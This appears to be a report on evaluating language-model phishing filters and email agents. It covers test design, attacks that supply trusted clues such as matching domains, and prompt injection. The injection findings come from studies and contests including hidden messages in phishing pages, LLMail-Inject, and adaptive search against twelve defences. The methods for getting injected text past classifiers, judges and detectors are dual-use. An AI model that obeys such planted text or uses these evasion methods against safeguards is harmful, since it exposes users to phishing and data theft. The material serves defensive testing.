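The accounting firm can do better by using its own archive. It would take a random sample of delivered emails from the past few months and have two people check each one for phishing that slipped through. Before sending the emails to an outside model, it would replace names and client details but leave the domains alone, because the filter needs them as evidence. A random sample contains few difficult cases, so the firm should collect a second set of legitimate emails that resemble phishing:

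| Legitimate email | What it has in common with phishing |
|---|---|
| A client shares tax documents through a cloud service | The sender and link domains differ |
| A bank asks the firm to confirm a payment today | It is urgent and asks for verification |
| An employee requests a password reset | It leads to a page that asks for a password |
| A new client writes for the first time | The sender has no history with the firm |
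| A supplier writes after changing its name | The domain is new |
| A partner sends a hurried note by phone | It has typos and no greeting |

The firm should score the two sets separately. The random sample estimates how often the filter will block legitimate mail in daily use, and the difficult set shows which kinds of email cause the errors. If the firm combined them, the false positive rate would depend on how many difficult emails it happened to collect.

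False positive rates also vary with the language of the email. Hasan and colleagues translated a set of mostly legitimate emails into Bangla, Chinese and Hindi. Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly flagged 2.4% of the legitimate emails in English and an average of 24.1% in the other three languages, while GPT-4o's rate rose from 10.0% to 13.7%. The translations may have introduced wording that a native writer would avoid, so the increase could be smaller for real mail. Still, a firm with Chinese-speaking clients can't assume that a false positive rate measured in English applies to those clients' emails.

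### What to hold constant

A comparison of two models is fair only if both receive the same emails in the same format, with the same prompts, and the tester interprets their answers the same way. Each of these choices can change the result.

Litvak gave the models the sender, subject, body and full link of each email, but not SPF or DKIM results, anything about the recipient's organisation, or whether the sender had written before. Litvak considers this a conservative test, because a real filter with more information should do at least as well. Message history would probably help, since it would show when a supposed long-standing supplier had never written to the firm. Sender authentication is less certain to help, because a phisher's own domain can pass those checks and a model might treat the pass as evidence that the email is legitimate.

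Litvak's format also makes domains easier to compare than they are in many real inboxes. An email often hides its link behind a button, and an assistant that reads only the visible text can't see where the link goes. Recall with the domain-matching prompt could be lower for such an assistant. Removing context can hurt too. When Litvak showed models only the links, without the emails, they wrongly flagged 33% of the legitimate ones.

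Testers also need a rule for unclear answers. Llama 4 Scout failed to give a readable 1 or 0 about 20% of the time. Litvak queried it again, then had GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 interpret whatever remained unclear. Hasan and colleagues left unreadable answers out of their results, which can inflate the score of a model that gives them mainly on difficult emails. It is better to score an unreadable answer by what the agent would do with it. If the agent would deliver the email, the answer counts as letting it through.

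Bartell (2026) gave ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini the same 2,000 human-written emails six times, with the same prompts, in *How Many LLMs Does it Take to Classify a Suspicious Email?*, a study for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. ChatGPT accepted all the emails, but its scores and categories were highly inconsistent. Copilot processed fewer emails but was reliable and accurate on those. Gemini returned inconsistent, partial or malformed results. Accuracy on the processed emails alone can be misleading. For example, a tool that judges 1,500 of 2,000 emails and gets 95% of those right has correctly judged only 71% of the full set.

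Bartell tested publicly available products without extra tuning, so some of the instability may come from the products rather than the models inside them. A company that calls a model directly and sets the temperature to 0 should see less variation, but probably still some. Litvak recorded one verdict per email for each combination of model and prompts, so his results can't show how often a verdict would change on a second try. The accounting firm could measure this cheaply by running 200 of its emails five times each.

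### Results for newer models

*AgentPhishing*, from October 2026, tests only one of Litvak's eleven models, Claude Haiku 4.5. Llama 4 Scout, Mistral Small 3.2, DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235B have public weights, so companies can keep running them indefinitely. For the others, *AgentPhishing* uses later models from the same companies, such as GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.6. Litvak's figures therefore remain useful evidence about prompts and test design, but they are a poor guide to which model to buy now.

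There is little evidence on how newer models handle ordinary, professionally written phishing. *AgentPhishing* includes emails that a model wrote without adapting them to the agent. Qwen3.7-Plus scored 0.12 on these emails, on a scale from 0 (best) to 1 (worst) that combines missed phishing, compliance with the phisher's requests and classification errors. The score rose to 0.95 once the attack adapted to the model.

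Abnormal AI's *Behavioral AI vs. General-Purpose LLMs* describes a test from March to June 2026 on 1,000 real attacks and 1,000 real safe emails, all labelled by human analysts. Claude Opus 4.8 flagged 53.9% of the attacks and classed only 40.0% of the safe emails as safe. Abnormal's own commercial product classified about 99% of each correctly. That product also uses information about senders' past behaviour and relationships, while each model saw only a single message.

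Real mail and human labels are what Litvak's test lacks, but Abnormal's results are strange. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 47.5% of the attacks and 88.0% of the safe emails. GPT-5 Mini flagged 4.5% of the attacks and 64.1% of the safe emails, so anyone who did the opposite of what it advised would have blocked 95.5% of the attacks and only 35.9% of the safe emails. (Abnormal defines the 88.0% and 64.1% as the share of flagged emails that were safe, but Haiku would then have flagged about 3,500 safe emails out of 1,000. They must be false positive rates.)

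When models do worse than chance, the cause may be the choice of emails, the prompt or the scoring. Both sets of emails came from mail that Abnormal AI's own system already handles, and the company says they don't represent ordinary inbox traffic. Outsiders can't yet find the cause, because the company lists publishing its test code or submitting to an outside evaluator as future steps.

Other results for Haiku 4.5 show that the false positive rate depends heavily on the test. In the newer benchmark, *AgentPhishing*, the model reported 2 of 58 harmless emails as phishing, or about 3%. In Litvak's test, it blocked 81.2% of the legitimate emails on average across his six general prompts. The tests used different emails and prompts. They also allowed different actions, since the model had to either open a link or block it in Litvak's test but could also archive a message or reply in *AgentPhishing*.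 A company can't assume that any of these rates will apply to its own inbox.

### Signs of a weak test

A test is weak if an accidental clue separates phishing from legitimate mail. The best way to find such a clue is to try simple rules before testing any model. On Litvak's main set, a one-line program that blocks an email whenever the sender and link domains differ would stop 92.7% of the phishing and 1.6% of the legitimate mail. GPT-4o-mini, told to check the domains, stopped 93.7% of the phishing and 3.8% of the legitimate mail. Because the model caught only one percentage point more phishing than the simple rule and blocked more legitimate mail, its results are not evidence that it understands phishing.

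*JEV vs. LLMs* (Malik, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) used a dataset of 1,500 emails without their message text. Each record has only the sender, the subject and a few details such as an urgency score, the number of spelling errors and whether there is a link. JEV caught 98.0% of the phishing, but its reported precision implies that it also flagged about 290 of the 760 legitimate emails (38%). A test without message text can't show how well a filter detects professionally written phishing, which may contain no spelling errors.

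Even a damaged character can be an accidental clue. Hasan and colleagues found five emails with stray symbols left by old email systems. The symbols did little harm, as the models still gave the right answer in 42 of 45 cases. But if a tester took phishing from an old archive and legitimate mail from a new one, such symbols could reveal which emails were phishing.

Duplicated templates make a test look larger than it is. If 1,000 phishing emails come from 20 templates, a model that recognises one template may get 50 emails right, and the result is only slightly more informative than a test on 20 emails. Abnormal AI removed repeated emails from the same campaign. *AgentPhishing* measured how much the wording of its generated emails overlapped and set a limit of 1.30 times the overlap in its unadapted emails. The most repetitive set reached 1.27. Litvak reports no similar check.

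Some reported results can't be right. Hasan and colleagues give GPT-4o a recall of 87.5% on a test set that they say contained 20 phishing emails, which would mean it detected 17.5 of them. Readers can often catch such errors by converting percentages back into counts.

Dead links matter when the filter can open links or look them up. Litvak notes that phishing links expire within hours. An agent that opens an expired link may find an error page and treat it as harmless, so the test would understate recall. If the agent checks a blocklist instead, the link may be listed by the time of the test even though it wasn't when the email arrived, and the test would overstate recall. A tester can prevent both errors by saving a copy of the page and the lookup results on the day the email arrives. (In Litvak's own test, the models only read the links, so expired ones made no difference.)

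Finally, a tester needs held-out emails, which nobody used while writing the prompts or choosing the threshold. Litvak developed his domain-matching prompts over three rounds on Gemini models, and he describes no separate emails for the final measurement. Trying the prompts on other models showed that they worked beyond Gemini, but not that they worked on other emails. He recommends that companies use a held-out set. The accounting firm could write its prompts using emails from January to June and test them once on emails from July and August. If a campaign appears in both periods, all of its emails should go into one set. Otherwise, the test will include emails almost identical to ones the firm used for tuning.

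## Testing against attackers who know the filter's rule

An attacker who knows the filter's rule writes an email containing the clue that the filter treats as a sign of safety. The email contains no text addressed to the model, such as hidden commands or forged verdicts. Litvak calls this signal inversion. In infrastructure phishing, the clue is the matching domain. A test set of ordinary phishing can hide this weakness because few of its emails contain the clue.

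### Good words in spam

Spammers used the same method against much simpler filters. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), studied filters that score an email by adding up a weight for each word in it. In a naive Bayes filter, the most popular kind at the time, the weight of a word is

log [ P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate) ]

A spam filter can give each word a weight, positive for words more common in spam and negative for words more common in legitimate mail. The filter blocks an email if the sum of its words' weights exceeds a threshold. A spammer can keep the whole advertisement and add "good words", which have negative weights, until the sum falls below the threshold.

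Lowd and Meek trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. A maximum entropy filter also adds up weights, but chooses them to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. They estimated how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through. Adding random dictionary words made spam more likely to be blocked, because so much spam already contained them. Words common in ordinary English but rare in spam worked much better. With the best source of words for each filter, a spammer who got no feedback needed 112 words against naive Bayes and 149 against maximum entropy. But the best source for one filter was the worst for the other, and a spammer who chose the wrong source needed 257 or 735 words.

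A spammer who could send test emails and see which ones the filter blocked needed far fewer words, only 29 against naive Bayes and 9 against maximum entropy. Finding those words took more than 60,000 test emails for each filter. Lowd and Meek point out that this number is reasonable for getting ten million emails through, but too high if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes in normal use, but it was easier for attackers with feedback to defeat because it gave a few words very large weights. Adding a single word could move a typical blocked email 63% of the way to passing. A prompt that tells a model to rely mainly on matching domains makes the decision depend even more heavily on one clue, which an attacker can guess without sending any test emails.

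Adding a sign of safety can also work better than hiding a sign of danger. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) describes tests in which adding or substituting words greatly reduced a filter's accuracy, while disguising words had little effect. The low-effort tricks phishers use against phishing-page detectors, such as blurring a copied logo, mostly hide signs of danger. In infrastructure phishing, the attacker does both by registering the domain, which removes a suspicious mismatch and creates a reassuring match.

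The only effective remedy Lowd and Meek found was frequent retraining. Their attacks cut the amount of spam the filters blocked by between 63% and more than 99%. After retraining on some of the altered spam, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had before the attacks. However, the spammer took words from the same list of 1,000 before and after the retraining, so the result doesn't show how the filters would perform against a new list. For a system prompt, the equivalent of retraining is for someone to rewrite it.

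*Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) proposes a different remedy, a filter in which content can raise an email's spam score but never lower it. A spammer then can't lower the score by adding words, even if they know which words look most legitimate. An email agent using this approach would treat a domain mismatch as suspicious but wouldn't trust an email more because its domain matched. However, such a filter has fewer ways to recognise legitimate mail, and an attacker can still remove whatever looks suspicious.

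### How infrastructure phishing changes recall

The plain prompt and the domain-matching prompt are two of five for which Litvak reports average recall on both kinds of phishing:

| Instructions in the prompt | Recall on other phishing | Recall on infrastructure phishing |
|---|---|---|
| Plain task, no advice | 54.9% | 81.2% |
| Put security first | 93.1% | 96.6% |
| Check that the domains match | 84.6% | 43.1% |
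| Distrust the email's content and check that the domains match | 92.4% | 46.5% |
| Block on any mismatch or doubt | 98.6% | 87.9% |

The plain prompt may have done better on the infrastructure emails than on the others because Litvak favoured links on trusted services such as Google Docs for his phishing set. A model without the rule could have treated those links as a sign of safety and an unfamiliar domain as suspicious.

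Which prompt is better depends on the mix of attacks. The plain prompt catches more phishing in total than the domain-matching prompt if infrastructure phishing makes up more than about 44% of it. But the plain prompt also blocks more legitimate mail. In Litvak's test, where nearly all the legitimate emails had matching domains, it blocked about 23% of them, compared with about 8% for the domain-matching prompt.

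The last two prompts in the table focus on the relationship between sender and link, but recall on infrastructure phishing is 41 points higher with the second. The first describes an email with matching domains as "likely safe". The second gives reasons to block and never treats a match as reassuring, which is close to the one-way rule in *Non-Negative Networks*. This difference may not explain the whole increase, because the second prompt also tells the model to lean towards blocking. With that prompt, one model blocked 5.0% of legitimate emails and another blocked 89.7%.

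The attacker's cover story also affects the block rate. Among the infrastructure emails, the models blocked 28.7% of those about client proposals and 35.5% of those about vendor contracts, but 51.3% of those that shared a file. The accounting firm receives proposals and contracts every week, so it should write its own test emails about them.

Litvak reports that these drops in recall are statistically significant, but they come from only 73 emails. Eleven models judging the same email provide less evidence than eleven separate emails would. A fall of 41 points is too large for the small sample to explain, but the differences between cover stories are much less certain.

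### What the models wrote when they were fooled

With the domain-matching prompt, the eleven models let infrastructure phishing through 457 times. In 176 of those cases, the answer was at most 50 characters long, often just the digit "1". Litvak searched the other 281 answers for key phrases and reports that 98% cited the matching domains as evidence that the email was legitimate.

That figure is hard to reconcile with his own breakdown, in which the most common pattern, citing domain consistency, appears in 65% of the 281 answers. The 98% probably counts any answer with at least one phrase on his list, including "no red flags", which need not refer to the domain. His summary describes the 98% more carefully, as answers "consistent with" trust in the matched domain. Even if that description is right, it applies to about 275 of the 457 bypasses, or 60%.

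Litvak also did not run the same search on answers that blocked the email. That comparison is needed because a model told to check domains will probably mention them whether or not it blocks the email. The recall figures are better evidence of the cause, because they come from the same models and the same emails, with and without the rule.

The most informative answers are the roughly 10% in which a model pointed out something odd but passed the email anyway. In one, Grok 4.1 wrote that the link's path was unusual but that this "does not override domain consistency". The prompt had told the models to base their decision "primarily" on the domains, which still allowed them to consider other evidence. These answers suggest that a model may be able to detect a problem that the prompt leads it to discount. A company could search its agent's logs for such remarks and have a person review those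 emails.

### The ten-email retest

Litvak also wrote a prompt that warns the model about infrastructure phishing and lets it block an email even when the domains match. With this prompt, GPT-4o-mini let through 17 of the 73 emails, Gemini 2.5 Flash let through 31 and Grok 4.1 let through 11. He picked ten emails that had got past all three models and reran them with the same models and prompt. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini each let through 9 of the ten, and Grok let through 7. He presents this as strong evidence that prompts alone can't do much more against infrastructure phishing.

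Litvak chose the ten emails because they had already passed, so the bypass rates of 70% to 90% don't support that conclusion. If the models had repeated their verdicts exactly, all ten would have passed again on each model. The retest does measure consistency, and five of the 30 verdicts changed even though he ran the models at temperature 0. A fair test of the limit would use new infrastructure emails and count every one. He also calls the ten emails "not synthetic", but only their links came from real attacks.

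The models' explanations are more useful than the rates. The models were prompted to consider whether the domain was well known, whether the email requested anything sensitive, and whether the context was plausible for the sender. None of the ten emails asked for a password. They invited the reader to look at a proposal or meeting notes, and the request for a password would come on the linked page. The models also couldn't check whether the sender and recipient had a project in common, so they were judging claims that the attacker had written.

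### Whether the attacker could really send the email

An attack belongs in the test only if somebody could carry it out. Litvak's sample infrastructure email does not clearly meet this condition. Its sender address and link both use flow.page, and nine of the eleven models classified it as legitimate with the domain-matching prompt. But no attacker registered that domain. Flowcode's *What is Flowpage?* (2021) describes flow.page as the company's service for building web pages, where each user gets an address that starts with the shared domain.

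A flow.page account lets a phisher publish a page but, as far as Flowcode's description goes, not send email. Flowcode also controls the domain's SPF record, so to send email from flow.page, a phisher would have to break into Flowcode's systems or forge the sender address. What happens to a forged email depends partly on the domain's DMARC policy, which the owner uses to tell receiving servers whether to reject, quarantine or deliver mail that fails the SPF or DKIM checks (Cloudflare, *What are DMARC, DKIM, and SPF?*). If flow.page has no strict policy, the forged email might still arrive, but without the domain's valid authentication.

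A second example has a similar problem. Litvak says an attacker registered linqapp.com, and criticises GPT-4o-mini for calling the domain "established". Gridinsoft's *Linqapp.com Reviews* gives the domain's age as 13 years, and Linq's *The Digital Business Card App* links to terms of service hosted there. The domain appears to belong to Linq, a business card company whose users can publish pages on it. A ScanMalware report from November 2025 flagged one such page for imitating the British telecoms brands BT and EE. GPT-4o-mini was therefore right to call the domain established, although it misjudged the email.

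The fall in recall to 43.1% is still good evidence of what models do when domains match, but weaker evidence of what a phisher with $10 could achieve, because some of the 73 emails might never reach the agent. Litvak has released his data, so a tester could sort the 73 domains into those an attacker controlled and those on shared services, then calculate recall for each group. Recall could be higher or lower for the domains that attackers controlled.

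### A test procedure

The tester starts by listing every clue that the configuration favours. These may be in the system prompt, lists of approved senders or the results of added tools. The model may also favour clues that nobody wrote down. Professional tone, for example, appeared as a supporting reason in 19% of the longer answers that Litvak searched. The accounting firm could ask its agent to explain its verdicts on 50 legitimate emails and add any clues that appear often in the explanations to the list.

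The next step is to work out how an outsider could supply each clue, and to check that this is possible:

| Clue | How an attacker could supply it | How the firm checks |
|---|---|---|
| Sender and link domains match | Registers one domain for both | Registers a test domain and sends a harmless email from it |
| The email passes SPF and DKIM | Sets up both for that domain | Reads the results when the test email arrives |
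| The link leads to a well-known service | Opens an account there | Confirms that outsiders can publish pages on it |
| The sender is a known client | Takes over the client's account | Counts these emails separately, since they cost far more |

The firm then writes phishing emails in pairs with the same story and wording, except that only one email in each pair contains the clue. This avoids a weakness in Litvak's comparison, where the infrastructure emails also had calmer language and different cover stories from the rest. Suppose the agent blocks 85 of the 100 emails without the clue and 45 of the 100 with it. The firm should also count how many pairs changed in each direction. If 42 emails passed only with the clue and 2 passed only without it, the clue almost certainly caused the drop. If the counts were 25 and 23, most of the changes would be noise.

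Running the same pairs with a prompt that lacks the rule shows whether the rule causes the lower recall. In Litvak's results, the domain-matching prompt had 41.5 points lower recall on infrastructure phishing than on other phishing, while the plain prompt had 26.3 points higher recall. These two gaps differ by 67.8 points. That difference is better evidence about the rule than either gap alone, because features that made the infrastructure emails equally easy or hard with both prompts cancel out.

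After testing the clues one at a time, the firm should test combinations of the ones that are easy to fake. An attacker who has paid for a domain can set up SPF and DKIM on it with little extra effort, and the agent may trust an email with three reassuring clues more than an email with one.

### What outside facts can add

Litvak suggests adding lookup tools to supply information that an email's text can't. He didn't test them, so his figures don't show how much of the lost recall they would restore. He names delay, cost and the difficulty of connecting the tools as open problems.

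Abnormal AI's comparison is only indirect evidence. Its product, which uses sender history, did far better than models given only single messages, but the product also differs from those models in other ways, so sender history may not explain the gap.

Checking a domain's age helps catch a phisher who registered the domain last week. For linqapp.com, though, the check would have supported GPT-4o-mini's mistaken verdict by showing that the domain was 13 years old. Domain-age data can also be wrong. PhishDestroy's *Domain Security & Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) gives February 2026 as the creation date of flow.page, although Flowcode was already describing the service in August 2021. A safer filter would count a new domain against an email but give no credit for an old one. It would still penalize some legitimate senders whose domains are new.

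A filter can catch phishing links by checking them against lists of reported sites. Testing on Litvak's emails can't show how well this works, because he took their links from two such lists. A filter that used the same lists would catch every link, but a real phisher can use a page that nobody has reported yet.

A filter that opens the link in an email can find evidence that the email itself lacks. ScanMalware's *Security Scan Report* (2025) covers the link in Litvak's flow.page example. The scanner found a page that imitated the American telephone company AT&T and had a link inviting visitors to update something. Litvak's sample email had promised a vendor agreement, so a filter that saw both the email and the page could have noticed the mismatch. The scanner rated the page as high risk with 88% confidence, partly because the page imitated a known brand on an unrelated domain. This is a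 single case, and a phisher can try to show automated visitors a harmless page.

Sender history is harder to fake, because the attacker has to take over a real account. But it is little help in judging an honest stranger, and an accounting firm wants new clients to be able to reach it.

The firm can estimate the benefit of a lookup before connecting it to the agent. Suppose 30 of its last 100 reported phishing emails had matching domains, and 20 of those 30 domains were less than three months old when the email arrived. A rule that blocks domains that young would catch those 20 and miss the other 10. Applying the rule to a sample of legitimate mail shows how many real senders it would block. If the rule catches enough phishing and blocks few enough real senders, the firm can run its email pairs with and without the lookup, keeping the model and the rest of the prompt the same. The firm then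 adds the lookup to the list of clues and needs new test emails from an attacker who has bought an old domain.

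## Testing against attackers who target the model

The model-exploiting attacker tries to change how the model evaluates the evidence or to stop it from giving a usable answer, whereas the rule-aware attacker only supplies evidence that the filter would have processed anyway.

Testers measure this danger with two kinds of test that are easy to confuse. In a fixed test, the tester collects hostile texts, runs each one through the filter and counts how many work. In an adaptive test, a person or program tries to beat this particular filter by repeatedly proposing texts, scoring how well they did, and revising the best attempts. A fixed test takes little effort to run and repeat, but most of its texts were written before the defence.

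### Fixed injections in phishing pages

In *Clouding the Mirror*, Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026) tested phishing websites that contain messages for the model inspecting them. The phisher controls the whole site, including its address, code and images, but must keep the page working as phishing without visitors noticing anything odd. A phisher can often do both by putting the message in the page's code, where the model reads it but the browser never displays it.

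The researchers built fake login pages for ten well-known brands. They placed each of 25 messages in eight places on these pages, which gave 2,000 pages. In repeated trials without any message, all four models recognised every page as phishing. An attack counted as successful if, with a message added, the model gave anything other than a valid verdict of phishing. The first three rows of the table show the share of pages on which the attack succeeded, and the last two show false positive rates on 250 legitimate websites.

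| Configuration | GPT-5 | Grok 4 Fast | Llama 4 Maverick | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, minimal prompt | 39.9% | 65.1% | 84.7% | 64.7% |
| Attack success, detailed prompt | 10.1% | 76.2% | 75.6% | 55.4% |
| Attack success, InjectDefuser | 0.3% | 26.1% | 61.7% | 36.7% |
| False positives, minimal prompt | 1.6% | 5.2% | 2.0% | 6.5% |
| False positives, InjectDefuser | 1.2% | 4.4% | 3.6% | 25.2% |

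The detailed prompt, which gave instructions for inspecting a page, helped GPT-5 a great deal but made Grok 4 Fast worse. InjectDefuser, the researchers' own defence, puts boundaries that the attacker can't predict around the page's content and instructs the model to treat everything inside them as untrusted. It also supplies a list of each brand's real domains when one is available, and checks that the answer has the right format. It lowered the attack success rate on every model, but it also made Gemma 3 much more likely to treat legitimate sites as suspicious.

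The most effective messages presented the page as something innocent, such as teaching material, rather than ordering the model to do anything. With the minimal prompt, they succeeded on 58.3% of pages with GPT-5 and 97.3% with Grok 4 Fast. Messages in the web address alone succeeded less often, but still worked 20.0% of the time with GPT-5 and 33.5% with Grok 4 Fast. The accounting firm's agent reads the full link in each email, so its test should include a few links with messages in the address.

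Some messages were meant to make the model refuse or answer in the wrong format, and Koide and colleagues count those outcomes as successful attacks too. That is correct if the system lets a page through when it can't read the verdict. If a company blocked such pages or sent them to a person, attacks would succeed less often than the table shows, although the company would need enough people to handle the pages.

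The defence did less well on real phishing. The researchers took 25 live phishing pages and tried three of the messages in three places on each, which made 225 test pages. With InjectDefuser, GPT-5 failed on 20 of these (8.9%), compared with 5 of the 2,000 artificial pages (0.3%). A company should not expect the 0.3% to hold for its own traffic, although the choice of messages may explain part of the increase and 25 original pages is a small sample.

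The researchers kept every message fixed, so the results don't measure how well InjectDefuser would work against an attacker who revised messages after seeing them blocked. They also assumed that visitors would miss the added text and didn't ask people whether they noticed it.

Koide and colleagues also searched real phishing sites for messages aimed at models, partly through the scanning service urlscan.io, and found no clear case. This suggests that the attack was uncommon when they searched, and it is better evidence than a lack of incident reports because they looked where phishers would put such messages. But the search can't be used to estimate a rate, and to start, a phisher needs only a short text that can be reused on many sites.

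### Fixed injections in phishing emails

Hasan and colleagues wrote six one-line injection templates that openly told the model either that the email was safe or that it should say so. They added each template to each of the 189 phishing emails they had rewritten in business language, which gave 1,134 test emails. GPT-4o let through 13 of them (1.1%), Grok-3 let through 18 (1.6%) and Claude Sonnet 4 let through 33 (2.9%).

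The injections probably backfired against two of the models. Without them, 24 of the same 189 emails got past Claude Sonnet 4 and 8 got past GPT-4o. At those rates, about 144 of the 1,134 emails with injections would have got past Claude and about 48 past GPT-4o, more than actually did. Assuming that the models had the same instructions in both tests, the crude injections seem to have helped these two detect the emails. Only Grok-3, which caught all 189 emails without injections, did worse when the templates were added.

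In another test, the researchers added one template to 1,000 phishing emails in their original wording. With the template, 12.3% of the emails got past Grok-3, 4.2% past GPT-4o and 1.3% past Claude Sonnet 4. Hasan and colleagues report the models' overall accuracy on these emails without the template, but not the share of phishing that passed, so some of the 12.3% might have got past Grok-3 anyway. A tester can measure the template's effect by running every email with and without it, as with the paired emails for the rule-aware attacker.

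These results don't show that injection in email is harmless. The templates are the first thing a beginner would try, and nobody improved them.

### People who revise their attacks

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest in which 839 people made 461,640 attempts to take over a simulated email assistant. Participants wrote emails that the assistant would read while doing an ordinary task for its user, such as summarising recent messages. To succeed, an email had to get past the defence and make the assistant send a particular message to a particular address. On the hardest level, the sent message had to contain a figure from somebody else's email. The setting was realistic, since Microsoft published a security notice in 2025 about prompt injection by email in its own Copilot assistant.

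The organisers told participants how each defence worked, how the assistant chose which emails to read, and what counted as success. After each attempt, participants learned which steps had worked, and they faced no penalty for failing. The organisers withheld the system prompt, the exact markers that one of the defences placed around untrusted text, the names of the assistant's tool and its settings, and all of the model's output.

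The five defences were a commercial text classifier, a language model prompted to act as a judge, TaskTracker, Spotlighting, and a combination of these four. TaskTracker checked a model's internal activity for signs that an email had changed its task. Spotlighting marked untrusted text and instructed the model not to follow instructions in it.

Fewer than 1% of the attempts in the first phase succeeded. One reason is that the emails that worked better on the model were also easier to detect. The assistant tried to send an email in response to about 34,000 of the 183,000 attempts that a defence detected (19%), but only 7,200 of the 180,000 that reached it undetected (4%). Participants had to write emails that were clear enough for the model to act on but ordinary enough to avoid detection. Many of the successful emails read like normal messages between colleagues.

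After the contest, the organisers collected the 25,323 first-phase attacks that had made the assistant call its email tool, and ran each defence on all of them. Two versions of the text classifier had recalls of 60.4% and 67.8%, while the judge had a recall of 99.4%. Teams that eventually got past the judge needed 506 attempts on average before their first success, compared with 89 for the classifier. These averages leave out the teams that never succeeded, and a few very persistent teams raise them.

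The judge had a recall of 99.4% on a fixed replay, which includes attacks that people had written to beat other defences. During the contest, on the hardest level with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant, 31.8% of the teams that tried to get past the judge eventually did. The figure was 60.0% for the text classifier and 16.6% for all the defences together. A buyer who saw only the replay result would overestimate how hard the judge is to beat.

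The organisers then strengthened the defences and ran a second phase, in which nobody beat the combined defences when GPT-4o-mini was the assistant. This is encouraging, but the second phase was smaller, averaging about 3,800 attempts for each combination of task, model and defence, compared with about 9,300 in the first. The organisers changed the classifier, the judge's prompt and several other parts together, so the result doesn't show which change helped.

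Meanwhile, the attacks became harder for some defences to recognise. On the second-phase attacks, the recall of the two text classifiers was only 42.5% and 48.7%, and the judge's fell to 96.5%, while TaskTracker's rose. A company that tested a text classifier only once, on first-phase attacks, would have been overestimating its recall within a few months.

Abdelnabi and colleagues later replayed attacks from the contest on other models. Of the replayed emails, 58.0% succeeded against GPT-4o, 47.0% against GPT-5 mini and 22.8% against GPT-5 with a high reasoning setting. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained specifically to resist prompt injection, 32.0% succeeded. On benchmarks built from fixed templates, attacks had succeeded less than 5% of the time against SecAlign and at most 0.2% of the time against GPT-5. Human-written attacks are therefore a much harder test than templates, even if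 nobody adapts them to the new model.

The researchers also had GPT-5.4 write 500 new attacks based on the methods people had used in the contest. Of these, 18% worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 2% on GPT-5.2. GPT-5.4 got no feedback and did not revise its attacks, so these rates don't show what a persistent attacker could achieve.

### Automated search against twelve defences

Nasr and colleagues chose and adapted an attack method for each of twelve published defences. For the defences against prompt injection in agents, they mainly used a search program. One language model wrote new attack texts, another rated how close each came to succeeding, and the program returned the best ones to the first model for revision. The tests ran on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles simulated email, calendars and office chat while an attacker controls some of the text it reads.

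Against most of the defences, the attacker eventually succeeded in more than 90% of test scenarios. Three of the defences change only the prompt, and the researchers tested two of these, spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, on AgentDojo. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues report success rates as low as 1% for AgentDojo's own fixed attacks and above 95% for the search.

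The size of that jump depends on the model. With spotlighting, the success rate rose from 1% to 99% on a version of SecAlign, from 28% to 99% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 0% to 47% on GPT-5 Mini. The fixed attack never worked on any of the eight GPT-5 Mini configurations, with or without a defence, so a company could not have used it to choose between those defences. The search succeeded on between 47% and 81% of scenarios, depending on the configuration.

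Four of the twelve defences are detectors that read incoming text and flag injections. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, the search beat one of them, PIGuard, in 71% of scenarios and the other three in 90% or more. The attacker had generous feedback because it could see the detector's confidence score. The agent completed 74% of its ordinary tasks without a defence but only 39% with PIGuard, so part of PIGuard's resistance may come from flagging too much harmless text.

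The gap between fixed and adaptive results isn't always this wide. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the strongest fixed attack with the strongest adaptive attack on each of several defences. On a small model, Qwen3-4B, the average success rate was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 11.5 points. The fixed attacks already did fairly well on Qwen3-4B, and the adaptive ones may have been weaker than those of Nasr and colleagues. A company therefore can't take a fixed result and add a standard correction for adaptive attackers.

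### What knowing the defence is worth

Nasr and colleagues measured how much it helps an attacker to know how one defence, MELON, works. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless request for a summary. If the agent takes the same action both times, the action probably came from the untrusted text, so MELON flags it.

With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, a search given no information about MELON succeeded in 76% of scenarios, by chance finding texts that triggered the action only in the first run. When the researchers gave the search full details of MELON's design, it quickly began to target that difference and succeeded in 95%. The gain was 19 percentage points, or about 15 of the 80 scenarios. Keeping the design secret would therefore have stopped one in five of the attacks that an informed attacker could carry out. That is a real benefit, but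 nobody should depend on it, and the result covers only one defence on one model.

Attackers can partly make up for missing knowledge with good feedback. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. They didn't tell participants that a defence might be present, but participants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it worked. In every scenario, at least one participant succeeded. In LLMail-Inject, by contrast, participants knew the defences but never saw the model's output. Neither study varied knowledge and feedback separately across many defences, so their relative value is still unclear.

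In the study by Nasr and colleagues, people and the search program both attacked the same 29 scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them with up to 800 queries per scenario, and the people together succeeded in all 29. This comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them tried each scenario while the search had only one run. Three people each attempted all 29 on their own. The best succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two. Automated search is therefore about as good as a capable individual, but a large group of people finds attacks that a single run of the search misses.

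### Why layers look strong in one study and weak in the other

In LLMail-Inject, adding layers of defence helped more than anything else. Nasr and colleagues conclude that stacking detectors does not solve the problem, because their attacks also got past combinations of detectors. The two findings are compatible because their success rates are calculated over different denominators.

| | LLMail-Inject | Contest, Nasr and colleagues | Search, Nasr and colleagues |
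|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the defence | How each one works | None | Varied, up to full details |
| Feedback | Which steps succeeded | The agent's reasoning and actions | The agent's output and usually a detector's score |
| Limit on effort | No penalty for failures | Shorter texts earned more points | 800 queries per scenario |
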